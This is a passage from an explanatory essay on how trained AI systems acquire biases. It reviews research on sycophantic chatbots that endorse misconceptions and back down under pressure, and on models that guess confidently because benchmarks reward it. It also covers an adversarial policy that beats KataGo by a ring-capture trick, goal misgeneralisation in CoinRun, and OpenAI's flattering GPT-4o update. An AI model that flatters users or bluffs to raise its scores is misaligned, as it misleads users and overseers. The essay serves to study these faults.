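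They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, checking whether raters preferred the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* says raters almost always did, but Analytics Vidhya, a data science website, says they preferred typical answers 17–19% more often, even when both were equally correct. The smaller effect is easier to believe, because if raters almost always chose the likelier answer, other qualities could have had little influence on their choices.

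Zhang and colleagues describe the raters' scores with the equation

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_base(y|x)

where r_true is the quality of the answer and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this into the reward formula has a neat consequence. Among equally good answers, reinforcement learning raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales, which is exactly what a lower temperature does. If α is 0.25 and β is 4, the power is 2. A joke that made up 40% of a model's answers, with three others at 20% each, would then rise to 57%.

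If most answers contain a mistake that raters cannot spot, training also makes that mistake more common. Raters with a harmless preference for familiar wording can therefore make a chatbot more biased than the people who wrote its training data, even if the raters don't make the mistake themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would keep this bias, and that larger preference datasets don't remove it.

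Typicality bias probably can't explain all the lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the model favoured one option over the others by more than a million to one. If the base model had favoured that option by only two to one, the exponent 1 + αβ would have to be about 20. The paper attributes the effect to training aimed at instruction following instead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds exceptions to the general pattern, with some models on some datasets being more varied than the text they should match.

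### Lists, jargon and length

A reward model may learn to strongly reward a feature that human raters only slightly prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured both human and reward-model preferences for five features of chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both texts had been through the model and differed mainly in that feature. One answer about exercise contained the phrase "helps maintain healthy blood pressure", which was "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon version. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the same pairs.

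The reward models mostly learned raters' preferences about lists. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. In the new pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice only about 15% of the time.

Answers with more jargon had a slight advantage in the training data, winning 54.4% of the time. Yet in the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The result for vagueness was similar, and the models and people also disagreed substantially about length. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. This somewhat understates the result, because people on average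 mildly disliked the features that the reward models favoured.

Some exaggeration would occur even if a reward model had learned the raters' choices perfectly. To reproduce a 54.4% preference for jargon, it must give jargon an extra 0.18 points, since 1/(1 + e^−0.18) is about 0.54. It will then score the jargon version higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, although raters chose it only slightly more than half the time. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap further. A 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to an extra 0.64 points, and with β = 4 that multiplies the odds of a list by about 13. A chatbot that used lists in 20% of its answers would then use them in about 76%.

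This doesn't explain why reward models preferred jargon while people preferred answers without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models use jargon as a sign of quality. Raters may have preferred expert answers that happened to be technical. Once the rewriting separated the jargon from the expertise, people stopped choosing it but the reward models did not. When the researchers added training pairs in which the jargon version lost, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points. Preference data can therefore correct the error, but this doesn't prove that the original data caused it. Christian and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that some of it came from the underlying language models.

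### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the best-known chatbot fault that people blame on human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots. After a chatbot answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Chatbots also gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it.

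The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They coded each feature as 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it, and fitted weights to the features to predict which answer the rater chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

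No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Raters mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user and also preferred truthful ones, so a chatbot could satisfy both preferences whenever the user was right.

Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when the user is wrong, using prompts about 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred an answer that endorsed the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. This may reflect a preference for detail or polish, because the brief corrections gave no reasons, while each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, as picked by another reward model. The Claude 2 reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake to the endorsements,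 but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time.

People also preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold these misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes are evidence that a well-written falsehood can persuade a rater, not that raters enjoy flattery. People rating replies to their own opinions might behave differently.

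Optimising for these scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt the user's wrong suggestion. But two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: slanted feedback, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so the reward can't have been its only source. A reward that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but this one did not.

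To test the effect of the faulty score, the researchers also told a model to agree with users and drew 4,096 answers from it for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, so the reward model often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

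Bharadwaj and colleagues found less exaggeration in newer reward models, which favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did. But when the chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they chose the agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers increasingly use models as raters, and replacing people with these judges would add a preference for agreement that the people didn't have.

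More recent work suggests that some sycophancy begins before models are trained on preference data. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at successive stages of training. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had been through later training. That later training began with instruction tuning, so examples of good answers may be enough to teach a model to back down, even before raters compare any answers. However, base models have little practice at conversation, so they may have held to their answers partly because they did not follow the exchange.

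Backing down can be sensible, since a user who objects may know something relevant, but a sensible reasoner would give up a shaky answer more readily than a firm one. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to defend as a reasonable response to evidence.

They also concluded that sycophancy comprises two behaviours with different origins. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide it into three. Across 948 situations involving social pressure, a program trained to tell the three apart by their text was right only 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, because the three respond most strongly to different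 inputs. Still, if sycophancy is several behaviours, it is less surprising that optimising one reward made some forms worse and others better.

### Guessing when unsure

Scoring can also lead a model to make errors even when every rater is fair and every mark is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this to confident falsehoods, which AI researchers call hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

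Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises the expected score however small p is, even at the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

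They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or simply p > t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure expects −0.6 and should abstain. This is the calculation about snakes and sticks with different prices. When a wrong answer costs nothing, the threshold for giving one falls to zero.

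Suppose one model correctly answers 70 out of 100 questions and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 70 correct answers but guesses on the other 30 and gets six right. If each correct answer earns one point and mistakes are not penalised, the second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, even though the second gave 24 false answers. If each mistake also loses three points, the second model's score falls to 4, while the first still scores 70.

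The way answers are marked explains why a model might keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, and argue that they would arise even if the corpus contained no false statements. Their proof links generating statements to the simpler task of telling true ones from false ones. They use the base model to classify a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, labelling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least about twice this classifier's error rate, less some small corrections. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier can do little better than chance on those missing from the corpus, and a model that names a date for one of them will nearly always be wrong.

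The proof can also be used to estimate how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict the text in its corpus very badly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

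Overconfidence is a better candidate for a structural error than jargon or flattery, because it can arise without writers making the mistake or raters liking it. People are overconfident too, and Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams. They think the difference is that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while developers judge models almost entirely by exams. The resemblance comes from a shared incentive, so finding that both people and models are overconfident would not show that the models had copied people.

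The argument is weak where it connects marking to training, because a benchmark usually measures a finished model and doesn't adjust its internal numbers. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They could do so indirectly if developers keep whichever training methods raise the scores. The effect would be more direct in reasoning models rewarded only for whether a program accepts the final answer, because the benchmark's rule is then also the training target.

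*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also contains no experiment that changes only how answers are marked. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing but don't separate these causes empirically. Its experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has similarly little knowledge in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

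Some confident errors are clearly not strategic guesses. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spells the word out, counts correctly. V3 probably failed because it processes text in chunks rather than letters. A penalty for wrong answers would have helped only if the model had some signal that its answer might be wrong.

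*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) takes this objection much further, arguing that language models hallucinate because their architecture gives them no way to detect that they lack knowledge. On this view, better marking could teach a model to say "I don't know" in contexts where its training data does, but not to recognise when it lacks the answer. That seems too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. It also describes a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs, but a model can still learn to guess less.

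The problem persists even in state-of-the-art systems, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research published in *Nature*. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only one copy. If the copy without the penalty guessed more when it was unsure, the scoring would be the cause. If both guessed equally often, the habit would have to come from their shared data or from an inability to tell when they were guessing.

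## Systems that learned without human examples

Every chatbot learns from human text and usually from human ratings, so people are always a possible source of its errors. A program that learns the board game Go only by playing against itself learns without human games or ratings. If it still makes systematic errors, then trained systems can acquire such errors without copying people. Such programs therefore serve as an imperfect control. People write the rules, design the network and sometimes supply hand-made hints about the board, but none of this contains a human player's mistakes.

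### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. For any position, a neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore how the game might continue and to choose a move. Training shifts the move probabilities towards the results of the search, and the estimate towards the result of the game. The improved network then plays the next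 games against itself.

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by 86. After the researchers blocked premature passes, this adversary lost every game.

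They then trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It wins by setting up one kind of position, in which it places a small group that looks dead and KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

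This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions from lost games, and it chose a losing move in all five.

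Yet the adversary is a poor player. On a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone.

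### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training against that version, the adversary won 47% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of network. The table gives the win rates of ring-capturing adversaries trained against each version.

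| Version under attack | 4,096 search steps per move | 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |
| New type of network | – | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the arms-race version, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 steps but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a fault unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. An adversary that exploited this fault won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

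The attacks that still worked mostly varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against another. It seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

### Why the blind spot exists

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. In one pair, the score, the safety of every group and the best next moves were the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is a bias in the strict sense, because an irrelevant change altered the judgement.

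The clearest difference inside the network appeared at layer 26 of about 40, in a few channels, each holding one value for every point on the board. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. The fault may begin earlier, since the retrained versions started to diverge from the older ones some layers before layer 26.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines each point with its neighbours, layer by layer. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it only on games against itself. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary tuned against it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

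They suspect self-play is the cause. If both players misjudge rings, neither will attack one, and no game will expose the mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a related problem in games where the result of perfect play from a position is known. Sometimes a player won from a losing position because its opponent, the same network, also played badly, and the network then learned from the misleading result. The program played Connect Four well but not perfectly, and in another game it failed badly until the researchers added a training signal tied to the rule for perfect play. *Impartial Games* (2022) had already reported that programs of this kind struggle with Nim, where the best moves depend on whether certain quantities are odd or even.

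But self-play may not be necessary for the ring fault. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 games from the original attack, they estimated the adversary's chance of success at 70.44% against a convolutional network and 23.91% against one that also had transformer layers. The convolutional network was vulnerable even though it had learned from people who could presumably handle a ring. Rings are rare in normal games, so perhaps neither human games nor self-play provides enough examples. The 23.91% figure may also be too low, because the test reused old attacks. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but that was before they trained a new adversary specifically to beat it.

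Human players do not seem to share this weakness. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend correctly virtually 100% of the time, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. But nobody has trained an adversary over millions of games against a frozen copy of a person, and people may have blind spots that only such an opponent would find.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

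*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In this original version, the coin is always at the far right and is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned the reward.

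The agent had no human player to imitate, and the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. It learned "go right" because of the inductive bias of the network and its training method, which apparently made that goal easier to learn.

An agent can collect many coins without looking for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

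Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation helped further. It is surprising that such a small change worked, because an agent that ignored the coin but still hit it by accident in half of those levels would lose only 1% of the possible reward. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

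The CoinRun system's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward, had each learned a different wrong goal. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

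People might not do better with the same experience. A person knows from other games that coins are worth collecting, whereas the agent had only the training levels to learn from. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was wrong. The researchers also compare these agents to people, who evolved under selection for having descendants but care more about food or love.

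More recently, researchers have looked for remedies that do not require a designer to guess what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs past the coin would have high regret on any level where the coin is out of its way.

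### Texture and shape

Image classifiers are a weaker control, because people supply the labels. But a label only names the object in a picture and does not specify how to recognise it.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Given a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three guesses. People mostly identify objects by shape. The same kind of network learned to use shape too when it was trained on restyled versions of the photographs, in which texture was a poor guide.

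*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) also traced the difference mainly to the data. Networks are usually trained on random crops of each picture. Those trained with less severe cropping, together with blur, noise and colour changes, classified pictures by shape most of the time. Changing the architecture or the training objective had a much smaller effect.

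The original test may have exaggerated the difference between people and networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons showing outlines. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into 36 squares and shuffled them. Twenty human participants kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a part.

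Shuffling was the more severe test, though. By the study's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the 80% probably understates how much the network relies on texture. The network still differs from people, but better training reduces the difference. After a modern training programme, the same type of network kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled pictures. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, which suggests that the shortcut depends on what is useful in the training images.

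### Altered images that also sway people

Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Machine and human errors are not sharply distinct even for these adversarial examples, which look like the clearest case of a machine error that people do not share.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that images which fooled many different networks also influenced people who had little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reported an influence on people. The second team included all seven researchers from the first, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The effect on people is also much weaker than the effect on networks. A network may confidently call an elephant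 a clock, while a person still sees an elephant with some odd speckling.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can tell how a network would label an altered image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that they can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, and much of it apparently came from educated guesses based on features such as colour and on the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. This weakens the claim that people understand the networks' mistakes, but it doesn't refute the evidence that altered images can influence people's quick judgements.

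Newer studies suggest that the answer depends on the network. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at pictures, and found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes respond to imperceptible changes in directions that are meaningful for the brain, while standard networks do not. However, such resistance doesn't guarantee that a network sorts images into categories as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated 20,000 digits near the point where networks are unsure or disagree, then used answers from 246 people to build a collection of digits that people also read differently. This is a milder kind of overlap, since a shape halfway between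 a 3 and an 8 should be hard for anyone to read.

### What carries over to language models

None of these systems can show whether a language model's framing effect or omission bias came from people. KataGo does not process language, so nobody can give it a choice between "90% survival" and "10% mortality", and its lack of a framing effect is no evidence that such effects require human text. Its known faults also look nothing like the standard human biases, so they do not suggest that those biases would appear without human text.

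The training also differs, because pretraining rewards a language model for reproducing what people wrote, including their errors, while self-play rewards only winning. The closest parallel to self-play is the later training of reasoning models on problems that a program can check. If some habit always accompanied correct answers in that training, a model might learn the habit, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, but we can't infer from the coin and maze experiments how often this happens.

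The systems that did learn from people may be more relevant. ImageNet's labels came from people who recognise a cat by its shape, and Ju and colleagues' networks were trained on a million games between strong human players. In both cases, the training data included people's answers or moves but not how they arrived at them, and the networks learned different methods that failed in cases where people's methods would not. Much of a language model's training text has the same limitation, so some of its errors may be unlike any human error even though people wrote the text.

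## Biases traced in systems in use

Systems in everyday use combine many design choices, so it is usually hard to say which one caused a fault. In three cases, investigators have found the design choice behind a fault and a way to repair it. An algorithm for choosing hospital patients underestimated how ill Black patients were, a version of ChatGPT flattered its users, and later versions kept mentioning goblins.

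### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, they use algorithms to score patients and find those who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

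The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. If equally sick patients should get equal scores, the algorithm was biased.

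Yet the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

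Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

To test whether the choice of target caused the bias, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

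| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group, which then accounted for more of the illness and less of the cost. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused the change, because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same.

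The researchers also simulated an algorithm with no racial gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses recorded in the following year, which a real algorithm would not have as data when selecting patients, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

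Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance, according to the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

Giving an algorithm more information can make this kind of bias worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain why with an example about crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. If the area has little effect on how people behave, that person is less likely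 to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the algorithm then makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. They trained two models to predict cost, one using only patients' current health and the other also using past costs and demographic details, including race. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with less information selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year. A developer who can predict only cost can therefore still reduce the bias by leaving out some inputs.

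Unusually for outsiders, Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later medical records. They contacted its maker only after they had finished. The maker then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

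Other researchers can run the team's code on the synthetic data, but they can't check the maker's figures. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the improved algorithm as a plan for a future release, so the 84% figure comes from a test on past data, not from hospitals using the new version.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the article did not name the algorithm. New York's regulators soon identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. On 25 October 2019, they told the company to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they objected that relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had better access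 to care.

A federal civil rights rule (Federal Register, 2024) prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which would presumably cover an algorithm like this one. Health care providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology found the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court voided some provisions in October 2025, and the rest remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

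In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced the end of liability for disparate impact under Title VI, another civil rights law. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Any harm from an algorithm that does not use race, like the one at the hospital, would usually be of this kind.

Such faults may be getting easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity, using a sample of 1,024 patients (about 3% of the data), could pick the least biased of the three outcomes in the table.

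### A reward for pleasing users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

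OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the next one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

That fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

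A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if neither signal changed. Suppose the total reward is

r = w₁ × r_primary + w₂ × r_thumbs

and a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. By the reward formula with β = 4, training then makes the odds of flattery about five times lower. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, flattery raises the total by 0.1, and its odds become about 1.5 times higher. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.

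Before its release, the updated model did well on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

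The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the update had just made such ratings a training target. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Flattery may also please users at first but become unpleasant or harmful over weeks, which a short trial would miss.

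The evidence about the cause is fairly weak. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which ones mattered. OpenAI does not report retraining the update without the thumbs signal, which could have shown whether that signal mattered.

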